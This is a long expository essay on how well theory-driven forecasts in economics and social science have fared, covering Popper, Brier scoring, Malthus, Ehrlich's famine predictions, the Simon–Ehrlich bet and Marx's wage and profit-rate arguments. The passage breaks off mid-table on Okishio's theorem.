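# The track record of forecasts derived from theory in economics and social science

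## What a theory-driven forecast is and how it can be scored

Economists and social scientists have often used general theories of how a society works to predict what will happen to it. Some predicted mass famine, and others predicted the collapse of capitalism, a depression after the Second World War or the decline of religion. Several of these forecasts were badly wrong. A few theory-driven forecasts came true when most informed people expected otherwise, and scholars still argue over others. This record is relevant to how much weight people should give a general theory when it implies that something large will happen.

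A theory-driven forecast is a claim about the future derived from a general account of how a system works, while an extrapolation extends past data. A demographer can calculate the next decade's population by assuming that birth and death rates will stay roughly the same, without any theory of why people have children. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a study of Marxist-Leninist thought, pointed out that an extrapolation that comes true shows only that the trend continued, whereas a claim that follows logically from a theory and comes true is evidence for the theory. Some claims use a theory's vocabulary without following from it. Jordan's example was Arnold Toynbee, the historian of rising and falling civilisations. If the West did disintegrate, later readers might admire Toynbee's foresight, but Jordan would consider the prediction a lucky guess.

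### The parts of a forecast

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a minimal example of such a derivation in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints. The general law is that threads of a certain kind break under any weight above one pound. The starting conditions are that this is such a thread and that it carries a two-pound weight. It follows that the thread will break.

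Forecasts about societies are rarely so simple. Suppose a town doubles the toll on its bridge from $2 to $4, and an economist forecasts that fewer than 9,000 cars a day will cross it next year. The core theory is that people buy less of something when its price rises. The starting conditions are that 10,000 cars a day cross now and that the town will actually collect the new toll. To derive the forecast, the economist also needs auxiliary assumptions, which are premises from outside the core theory. These are that the ferry upstream keeps running at its old fare, that no large employer opens on the far bank, and that a $2 increase is enough to deter more than a tenth of drivers. If 11,000 cars a day cross next year, the forecast is wrong, but the economist can't tell why from the traffic figure alone. The ferry may have gone bankrupt, or the original count may have been low because it was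 taken in a holiday week. Or drivers may not respond to price at all, which would count against the theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the same difficulty in physics. The nineteenth-century astronomers Adams and Leverrier assumed Newton's mechanics was correct and calculated that an unseen planet must be pulling Uranus off its expected path. Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune where they had predicted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's mechanics and blamed the atmosphere or asteroids blocking the view. Hilary Putnam added that the premises linking a theory to a prediction are sometimes general claims too, so a failed prediction does not show which generalisation is false. Popper came to accept that scientists may legitimately revise auxiliary assumptions, but he objected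 to revisions whose only purpose was to save the theory.

A defender who blames a failed forecast on an auxiliary assumption may be right, but that is little help to anyone who relied on the forecast. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The event may still happen for other reasons, but the argument no longer supports much confidence in it. A sound theory can therefore produce a poor forecast, and people can easily place as much confidence in the forecast as they do in the theory.

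### Conditional prediction and prophecy

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper criticized the belief that history follows a course which social science can discover and predict. He called this belief historicism and had Marxism chiefly in mind. He argued against it mainly by distinguishing conditional predictions from unconditional historical prophecies, a distinction he set out most plainly in a lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). A conditional prediction has the form "if X happens, Y will happen". For example, if the water in a kettle is heated enough, it will boil. Popper thought economics could supply such predictions too, such as that a black market will develop where goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. An unconditional historical prophecy asserts that Y will happen without stating any condition.

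Popper thought unconditional predictions were sometimes legitimate. A physician who has diagnosed scarlet fever can tell the patient to expect a rash, because the diagnosis establishes that the condition holds. Long-term predictions also require the conditions to stay in place, which he argued happens only in systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system's motions repeat and immense empty distances shield it from interference. Modern society, by contrast, is open to outside influence and keeps changing, often in unprecedented ways.

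Two further arguments support this one. The first is that, unlike a law, which holds wherever its conditions are met, a trend lasts only as long as whatever sustains it. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper remarked, in a text reprinted by Farnam Street, that nobody should expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper spoke of a "poverty of imagination" because people who believe in a trend tend not to imagine what could end it. The second argument is that discoveries affect the course of history, and no scientific method can predict today what people will discover tomorrow, so no such method can predict the course of history either. This applies especially to forecasts that depend on engineers or farmers failing to find something new.

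Critics have answered that the conclusion is too strong. A commentary from the Mises Institute, a free-market organisation, argues that the argument from knowledge, even if correct, rules out only knowing the whole course of history. We might still know some particular thing about the future, perhaps even that capitalism is doomed. The philosopher Richard Hudelson, whose 1980 reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, denied that Marx confused trends with laws and argued that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Popper himself allowed that conditional predictions can test social theories, in a 1957 preface that naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*. These replies weaken the case for impossibility, but anyone who moves from "if X, then Y" to "Y will happen" must still, as Popper argued, give a reason to think that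 X holds and will go on holding.

### What follows from a change, and when an event comes

Forecasts also differ in whether they include a date. Roehner, Sornette and Andersen, in *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, call a prediction structural when it states what follows from a change in a system, and temporal when it states what will happen at a given time. Most predictions in physics are structural, such as the prediction that quadrupling a pendulum's length doubles the time each swing takes. A weather forecast is temporal.

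Roehner and colleagues' main social example is Quebec. In 1900, when British forces relieved the besieged towns of Ladysmith and Mafeking in the Boer War, crowds celebrated in Toronto, while in Montreal French-Canadian and loyalist students clashed over a French flag. An observer could have inferred from these reactions that Canada was deeply divided. The major separatist disturbance came in 1970, and Roehner and colleagues doubt there is any simple reason it came then and not twenty years earlier or later. They compare it to forest fires. Dryness makes large fires possible, but a fire also needs wind, heat and carelessness, so dryness and fires may hardly correlate over a couple of decades.

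A theorist can understand a system fairly well and still be unable to say when something will happen. This also gives theorists an easy excuse for leaving out dates. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin maintained that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know its speed. Jordan replied that a claim about direction is incomplete unless it takes account of the forces pushing the other way. A forecast that a single great event will occur some day, such as "capitalism will fall", can never turn out false, because the event could still happen later. It also gives little guidance to people who must decide what to do this year. A structural claim such as "if the toll doubles, traffic will fall" can be tested without a calendar date, because someone can double the toll and count the cars within a reasonable period.

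### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a deadline and a probability, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper by Brier. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives the form that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36.

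| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% improves its Brier score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the higher forecast scores better on average only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. In the long run, forecasters score best by stating the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Published scores depend on which version of the rule is used. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes Brier's original version, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so a 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 1.62.

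A single average hides two different abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination whatever. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, describes the standard way of separating the two, which for the Brier score comes to:

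score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events occur, so no forecaster can change it. In an invented example, an expert forecasts 100 events, of which 40 happen. The expert gives 40 of them a 90% chance, and 28 of those happen. The expert gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 12 happen. The expert is overconfident in both directions, because the true frequencies are 70% and 20%. Adding miscalibration (0.022) to uncertainty (0.240) and subtracting discrimination (0.060) gives a score of 0.202. If the expert had sorted the events into the same two groups but forecast 70% and 20%, the score would have been 0.180.

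Whether 0.202 is a good score depends on the baseline, a simple rule that the forecast has to beat. One baseline is to forecast the overall frequency of the event every time. If that frequency is q, the rule scores q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, which here is 0.24. The expert beats it by about 16%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an article on prediction tournaments, calls such a rule the "lazy" forecaster. The rule scores extremely well on rare events. If revolutions broke out in 2% of country-years, someone who always said 2% would score just under 0.02 without knowing anything else about revolutions. Other baselines, which assume no change or that the recent trend continues, can be hard to beat. According to Jensen (2019), in *The politics of physicists' social models*, economic models with hundreds of variables predict growth not much better than the rule that next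 year will be like this year.

Little of this arithmetic applies directly to the famous theorists, because they seldom stated probabilities and most are remembered for one or two large claims. When a writer calls an outcome inevitable, we can fairly read that as a probability close to 100%, which brings a penalty close to 1 if the outcome fails to arrive. But Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, warn that nobody can reliably estimate accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones picked out after the event. Historical cases are picked this way, since people remember spectacular failures and surprising successes. Such cases can show how theory-driven forecasts go wrong, but estimating how often they go wrong takes large collections of forecasts made in advance, such as the one the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered from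 experts over twenty years.

Martin and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a forecast may score poorly. The model may be bad, or the outcome may depend partly on chance that no model could predict, as with the roll of a die. They cite an earlier model of how far messages would spread on Twitter. Its predictions were almost perfectly accurate on average, but it explained only about a third of the variation between individual messages. A failed forecast may therefore be stronger evidence that someone stated it too confidently than that the theory is wrong.

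### Which past cases to compare

To judge a new claim by the track record of past ones, one has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases to compare it with. This choice can largely determine the answer. Physics and social science are the two obvious candidates because people in both fields derive forecasts from general theories, but the fields have very different reputations for success. The choice between them is pressing for qualitative arguments about advanced AI, in which people also draw very large conclusions from general premises.

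To explain the difference in reputation, Jensen stresses conservation laws. Climate models can rely on energy and momentum being conserved over long periods and under changed conditions, and an atom keeps its identity through every chemical reaction, whereas people keep changing under the influence of those around them. Jordan also observed that a social forecast can alter the behaviour it describes, whereas writing down the date of an eclipse has no effect on the sun. A warning, for example, may lead people to prevent the danger, which makes it a self-defeating prediction that is useful even though it turns out wrong.

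The contrast between physics and social science is less sharp than it looks. Popper insisted that repetitive systems like the planets are exceptional even within natural science, so physics owes part of its standing to an unusually favourable case. His example of the black market shows that social theory can also make firm conditional predictions. A new argument's similarity to the cases in each class probably matters more than its field.

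The same questions apply to each historical case, beginning with famine. What did the theory imply, and with which auxiliary assumptions? What did its adherents forecast, by what date, and how confidently? What happened, and would a simple baseline have done as well? Which premise failed, or held when critics expected it to fail? How do the theory's defenders reply?

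## Famine forecasts from Malthus to The Population Bomb

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798. He was responding to William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected human society to go on improving. Malthus argued that the pressure of population on the food supply would always prevent this. The population of the United States had doubled in about 25 years, and he took this as the rate of growth when people have plenty of land and little reason to delay marriage. He assumed that every 25 years farmers could add an amount equal to everything they grew at the time, which he considered generous. Population would then increase in the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and food in the series 1, 2, 3, 4. After 225 years, or nine doublings, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. For Britain, starting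 from seven million people, he calculated that after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

Since people can't live without food, these totals could never occur. Malthus used them to show that something must always hold population down. Positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, raise the death rate, while preventive checks, such as late marriage, lower the birth rate. In his account, these checks work continually. When the food that used to feed seven million must feed eight million, wages fall, food prices rise and couples put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate more land, conditions ease, and population starts to grow again. Malthus criticised an earlier writer, Robert Wallace, for supposing that population would outgrow the food supply only in the distant future.

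The essay therefore doesn't predict a famine by any particular date. Most of it amounts to a conditional prediction that if living standards rise and nothing restrains births, population will grow until standards fall back. But Malthus also concluded that this pressure would always prevent "any great permanent amelioration" in the condition of the poor, which turned out to be wrong.

### How well the model fits England

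Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, fitted a Malthusian model to English wages and population between 1250 and 1870. In its simplest form the model is:

log real wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The coefficient α measures how strongly land limits production. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and wages fall as population rises. If α were 0.5, doubling the population would cut real wages by about 29% unless productivity improved.

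England behaved much like this for more than three centuries. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and other plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity grew little in between, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it did not grow at all before 1600.

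Malthus also thought that higher wages make population grow faster, but the English evidence for this is weaker. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. The lower estimate assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year, and its margin of error includes zero. After a plague, the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half its loss, depending on that assumption. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries, contrary to the "iron law of wages", which holds that they always fall back to that level.

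After 1600 the old relationship between wages and population began to shift. Productivity grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Coal also made land less of a constraint. Most energy had come from draught animals, human labour and firewood, all of which require fields or forests. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 65 petajoules in 1560 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied 1,689 of the later figure. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the century after 1760. This matters because of the formula for the wage towards which their model economy tends:

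long-run log wage = constant + μ ÷ (α × γ)

Here μ is productivity growth and γ is the response of population growth to income. When γ is small and α is falling, even modest productivity growth supports much higher wages. If productivity grows 6% a decade, the long-run wage is four times its no-growth level with a pre-industrial α and nineteen times that level with the α of 1860.

England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million. Wages stagnated for part of that time, but living standards did not fall back to medieval levels. Later in the nineteenth century, the link between income and births reversed, and fertility fell as people became richer. Malthus had described the preceding five centuries fairly well, but he published just as the conditions behind his model were ending.

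### Famine by 1975, or by the early 1980s

In the 1960s several writers revived Malthus's argument and predicted when famine would come. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, regarded mass famine in poor countries as unavoidable and thought the United States would have too little surplus grain to help everyone. They proposed triage, in which American food would go only to countries that it could save. They placed India and Egypt among those beyond saving.

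The biologist Paul Ehrlich, known in the 1960s mainly for his research on butterflies, praised this scheme. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) set out the best-known version of the famine forecast. He wrote it with his wife Anne, though the publisher credited only him, and it sold over two million copies.

Ehrlich started from the fact that a population grows as long as births exceed deaths. Public health programmes had cut deaths quickly. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954, largely because DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Ehrlich did not expect births to fall as quickly, because evolution had given people a strong urge to reproduce. About 40% of people in poor countries were also under 15 and would soon have children themselves. Food production in those countries had lagged behind population since about 1958, and in 1966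 the world had 2% less food per person than the year before. Either births had to fall or deaths had to rise, and Ehrlich thought it was too late for lower births to prevent the coming famines.

Ehrlich's stated certainty varies across the book. In the prologue he wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Later he wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's", and he judged that most of the evidence was on the pessimists' side. His 1967 article in *New Scientist* gave the period as 1970 to 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). The prologue, read literally, expresses complete certainty, but a generous reader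 could take all these statements as a probability of perhaps 90%, which would still give a Brier penalty of 0.81.

Ehrlich also quoted other forecasters. Later writers often attribute to him the statement that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but he was quoting Raymond Ewell, who thought India might manage it by 1990 or 2000. The agricultural economist Louis Bean, unusually, gave odds.

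| Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Paddocks, 1967: mass famine by 1975 | Unavoidable | Regional famines |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Certain in the prologue | A few million famine deaths |
| Ehrlich, 1968: world death rate rises substantially | Certain | Fell from about 13 per thousand around 1970 to 10 in the late 1980s |
| Ewell, 1967: India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | Firm opinion | India fed about 180 million more |
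| Bean, 1968: Indian grain harvests stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years | Two to one | 94, then 99.5, then 108 million tonnes |

Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and other countries killed an estimated few million people in the 1970s, and estimates for the 1980s are lower. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, several years before Ehrlich wrote, had killed at least 15 million people and perhaps more than 40 million. Famine totals leave out most people who die of disease because they are malnourished. In 2009 Ehrlich put all deaths from hunger since 1968 at 200 to 300 million, or about five to seven million a year. He had cited an estimate of three and a half million for 1968, when the world had about half as many people as in 2009, so his own figures do not show the surge he forecast.

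World death rates had been falling for decades, and they continued to fall. A baseline forecast that extended this trend would have been more accurate than the famine forecasts.

### Which premises failed

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed even though he was roughly right about population growth. World population grew by nearly a billion between 1968 and 1980, much as he expected. United Nations demographers projected in 1963 that the world would have 6.1 billion people in 2000, which was about the actual number, though in 1968 they raised the projection to 6.5 billion.

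The most important failure was in the premises about farming. Ehrlich wrote that American agriculture was already so efficient that the prospects of greatly increasing its output were dim. American maize yields then rose from about 80 bushels an acre in 1968 to about 110 in 1979. He knew of the new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and remarked that nobody could yet evaluate their potential, so he should have treated the famine as uncertain too. With fertiliser and irrigation, these varieties raised India's wheat harvest from 12 million tonnes in 1964–65 to 20 million in 1969–70. World cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes a hectare in 1961 to 2.2 in 1980, and they now exceed 4.

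Ehrlich also gave too much weight to the poor harvests of 1965 and 1966. He acknowledged that food per person in 1967 was likely to be 5 or 6% higher than in 1966, but attributed the increase largely to good weather. He mocked people who greeted each dip in the birth rate as the end of the population explosion, but his own reading of the harvests needed the same caution. He was more accurate in doubting that India would be self-sufficient by 1971, since it went on importing grain in bad years until the mid-1970s. By 1980, though, India's grain output and population had both grown by about a third since 1967–68.

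Births per woman also fell, from about five worldwide in the late 1960s to under four by 1980. This mattered greatly in the long run, but it can't explain why the 1970s passed without mass famine, because most of the people who needed food in 1975 were already alive in 1968.

A less obvious premise was that famine follows directly from too little food per head. The economist Amartya Sen challenged it in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). People starved in Bangladesh in 1974 although food availability per head was higher than in neighbouring years, because floods had put labourers out of work and they could not afford rice as prices rose. Sen's account implies that a country may escape famine in a bad year if its government gets money or grain to the poor. A forecast of famine deaths therefore needs assumptions about harvests, governments and markets, and Ehrlich said much less about the last two.

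### Forecasts from a curve and from a computer model

A paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot makes a useful contrast. They published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science* in 1960. They took estimates of world population over some two thousand years and fitted a curve:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the date approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the formula's divisor approaches zero and the predicted population approaches infinity. For a while the actual population was higher than predicted, with 4.1 billion people in 1975 against a predicted 3.6 billion. The formula then gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.9 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world had roughly 8.3 billion people.

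Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that cooperation lets larger populations grow faster, but their equation has no terms for births, deaths or food. As an extrapolation, it was fairly accurate for about thirty years, but it gave no indication of when it would stop working. Ehrlich's argument produced less accurate forecasts over a shorter period, but its premises could be examined separately. A sceptic in 1968 could have looked at the trials of new wheat and doubted one of them.

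*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", population and industry outgrew what the planet could support and then collapsed during the twenty-first century. The book presented several scenarios rather than a single dated forecast. In 2008 Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with these scenarios and found that the world had stayed close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 and found that the data best matched two other scenarios, one with more abundant resources, which also ends in collapse, and one in which technology prevents the worst. These comparisons support the model less than they seem to, because its scenarios are similar until roughly the present and diverge afterwards. Data up to 2020 can therefore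 hardly show whether a collapse is coming.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon held nearly the opposite theory. He argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to find new deposits, use less and invent substitutes until the resource ends up cheaper than before, and that a larger population would include more inventors. In 1980 he publicly offered to bet that any raw material his opponents chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich, John Holdren and John Harte accepted. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each on 29 September. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less.

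The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Accounts of the bet disagree about how far prices fell after inflation. Some say nearly 58%, which treats the $576 cheque as a share of the original $1,000, and others say 36%, which is the better figure. The higher figure seems to mix 1980 and 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the metals would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep their value. If the $576 was in 1990 dollars, they cost about $1,004 that year, or 36% less.

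Economists have since asked whether Simon was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, ran the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, excluded war years and found that Simon would have won about 70% of the time. That exclusion is hard to justify, because someone who bets on the next ten years can't leave out the wars. Pooley and Tupy's preference for pricing goods in hours of work is easier to defend. If wages grow faster than the price of copper, copper has become easier to afford, even if its price has outpaced inflation. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better Lucky Than Good*, analysed the bet as a financial contract and attributed Simon's win more to luck than to skill.

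These percentages rest on less evidence than they appear to, because bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten years, and there have been only about a dozen separate decades since 1900. The decade of Simon's bet was also unusual, since metal prices were high in 1980 and an international cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Simon's win is modest evidence against the view that a growing population must make metals more expensive within ten years. It has little bearing on famine, since the bet did not cover food. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, and most of the trends were environmental.

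### Ehrlich's defence and the verdicts after his death

Forty years after the book, Paul Ehrlich conceded its main error in an interview with Publishers Weekly, *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*. He said that the green revolution, the spread of new seeds and fertilisers, had been more successful than he and Anne had expected. They otherwise maintained that their warnings had prompted action and that the danger was still ahead. In 2009 they wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future.

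The warnings in *The Population Bomb* are unlikely to have averted the famines it forecast. If they had, the forecast would be a self-defeating prediction and its failure would be to the Ehrlichs' credit. But Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred the new wheat, began work in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. The policies most often linked to the book, India's mass sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977 and China's one-child policy of around 1980, came too late. Ehrlich had also ruled out this defence in advance by writing that the famines would come in spite of any crash programme.

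The claim that only the timing was wrong is harder to refute, because it comes with no new deadline. Food per person has risen since 1968 while population has more than doubled, the opposite of what the original argument implied. A future shortage caused by climate change or exhausted soils would vindicate some of the Ehrlichs' environmental concerns, but the claim that farmers could not feed the population of 1980 would still be wrong.

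Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) focuses on his science, especially the 1964 paper in which he and Peter Raven introduced the idea that plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, presents him as a scientist who felt a duty to speak out. *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), from a hunger charity, credits him with drawing attention to a dramatic rise in the number of people exposed to hunger. But United Nations estimates put the number of undernourished people at about the same level in around 2010 as in around 1970, because the undernourished share of the population roughly halved while the population nearly doubled.

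Other writers were much harsher. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, contrasted the forecasts with the very low birth rates and shrinking workforces of countries such as South Korea, Japan and China. According to the *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) in *Nature*, the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the sterilisation programmes in India and the one-child policy in China, and Ehrlich never expressed regret for this. The obituary also credits the book with helping to make contraception more widely available. It is less convincing on the formula Ehrlich and Holdren proposed in 1971, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence times technology. The obituary objects that population cancels out, because affluence is total consumption divided by population. The algebra is correct, but if consumption per person stays the same, twice as many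 people still consume twice as much.

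## Marx on wages, profits and revolution

Karl Marx, the German philosopher and economist, agreed with Malthus that most workers would stay poor, but he blamed the way capitalists invest rather than population growth. He derived three forecasts from his theory of capitalism: workers' misery would grow, the rate of profit would tend to fall, and workers would overthrow capitalism where it was most advanced. These forecasts rest on different premises and have fared differently, though critics often dismiss them together.

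### Whether workers would become poorer

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx argued that competition forces capitalists to reinvest their profits, and that as they grow they spend more on machinery relative to wages. In his example, a capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, triples to £18,000, of which only a fifth goes on wages. The wage bill therefore rises by only 20%, from £3,000 to £3,600. Workers displaced by machines, he argued, join an "industrial reserve army" of the unemployed and half-employed, whose competition for jobs holds wages down. If wages rise anyway, firms expand more slowly or buy more machines. Marx described Wiltshire farmers who had to raise weekly pay from 7 to 8 shillings in the 1850s, bought machinery, and soon had more labourers than they needed.

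Readers have disagreed ever since about what this implies. The absolute reading is that workers' living standards fall or at best stagnate. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote that the modern labourer "sinks deeper and deeper", and *Capital* describes an "accumulation of misery, corresponding with accumulation of capital". The relative reading is that workers may be able to buy more but fall further behind capitalists. Marx accepted that wages could rise as long as they did not threaten profits, and wrote that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low". In 1863 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, said that the poor were growing less poor while the rich grew richer. Marx replied that, if so, the workers had remained "relatively just as poor". He called the growth of the reserve army and of pauperism an absolute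 general law, but added that many circumstances modify it.

The absolute reading describes the British economy of Marx's youth fairly well. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Allen named this period after Engels, who described its results in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster between 1780 and 1840 than Allen estimates, but Allen replies that even Clark's figures contain a pause.

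In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, profits rose, and capitalists, who did nearly all the saving, invested part of the gain. By the middle of the century the country had accumulated enough machinery, housing and railways to match its technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. The model also implies that wages would hardly have lagged if the population had not been growing, so Malthus was partly right about why they lagged. Marx was right that income was shifting towards capitalists, but he mistakenly assumed that further investment would keep displacing workers quickly enough to hold wages down.

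When *Capital* appeared, wages had already been rising for two or three decades. Marx cited official counts of paupers, which rose by 14% between 1855 and 1865, but by his own figures the population grew by about 12% in a similar period. He also acknowledged focusing on the worst-paid workers. British real wages are now several times what they were in 1900, which rules out the reading that workers would become poorer in absolute terms as a long-run forecast for rich countries. The claim that work itself would get worse, whatever workers were paid, has done little better, since the working week is far shorter than in the 1860s and small children no longer work in factories.

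The relative reading has a more mixed record. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to about 60% by 1900. It has fallen again in many countries since about 1980, and Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) suggests that recent American decades broadly resemble the British pause. Marx forecast a continuing tendency for profits to outgrow wages, and the nineteenth-century recovery counts against that. A forecast that this would happen for long periods would have held up well.

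### Why the rate of profit should fall

Marx, in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, called the falling rate of profit "the most important law of political economy". He worked out the argument in drafts that Engels edited after his death and published in 1894 as *Capital Vol. III*. Marx measured the value of goods by the labour needed to make them. In his account only living labour creates new value, while machines and materials pass on the value they already contain. The rate of profit is then:

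r = s ÷ (c + v)

Constant capital, c, is what capitalists spend on machinery and materials, and variable capital, v, is what they spend on wages. Surplus value, s, is the value workers add beyond their wages, and s/v is the rate of exploitation.

If c, v and s are each £100, the rate of profit is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. If firms mechanise until c is £400 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. But machines also make workers more productive, and employers may keep most of the gain. If s rises to £300, the rate becomes 300 ÷ 500, or 60%, higher than before the firms mechanised.

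Marx insisted that the rate of profit would fall even if exploitation increased. In one of his examples, exploitation doubles from 50% to 100% while the rate drops from 40% to 20%. This shows only that such a fall is possible, because other numbers give the opposite result. A stronger argument from his defenders is that capitalists can't take more than all the value that workers add, so r must always be below (s + v) ÷ c. If c grows without limit relative to the labour employed, this ceiling eventually falls, however little workers are paid. In the example with £300 of surplus value, though, the ceiling is still 100%, and the technical progress that puts more machines in factories also makes each machine cheaper. Whether c outgrows everything else is therefore an empirical question.

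*Capital Vol. III Part III* lists six influences that counteract the fall in the rate of profit: cheaper machinery, longer or more intense work, wages below their normal level, a pool of unemployed people who make labour-intensive industries profitable, foreign trade, and the growth of companies such as railways, whose investors accept low dividends. Marx concluded that the law of the falling rate of profit "acts only as a tendency" and that its effects become pronounced only in certain circumstances and over long periods. He didn't estimate how strong the tendency or the opposing influences were.

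### Okishio's theorem and the replies to it

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more basic problem with Marx's prediction that the rate of profit would fall. He assumed that capitalists adopt a new technique only if it lowers their costs at current prices. He proved that if competition then equalises profit rates and the real wage stays constant, the new equilibrium rate of profit can't be lower than the old one and is normally higher.

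In a hypothetical economy that produces only corn, farmers grow 100 bushels with 40 bushels of seed and 40 days of labour, and pay wages of one bushel a day. They then find a method that needs 60 bushels of seed but only 15 days of labour for the same harvest.

| Method and daily wage | Total cost | Rate of profit | Workers' share of net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, 1 bushel | 80 | 25% | 67% |
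| New method, 1 bushel | 75 | 33% | 38% |
| New method, 1.5 bushels | 82.5 | 21% | 56% |
| New method, 1.78 bushels | 86.7 | 15% | 67% |

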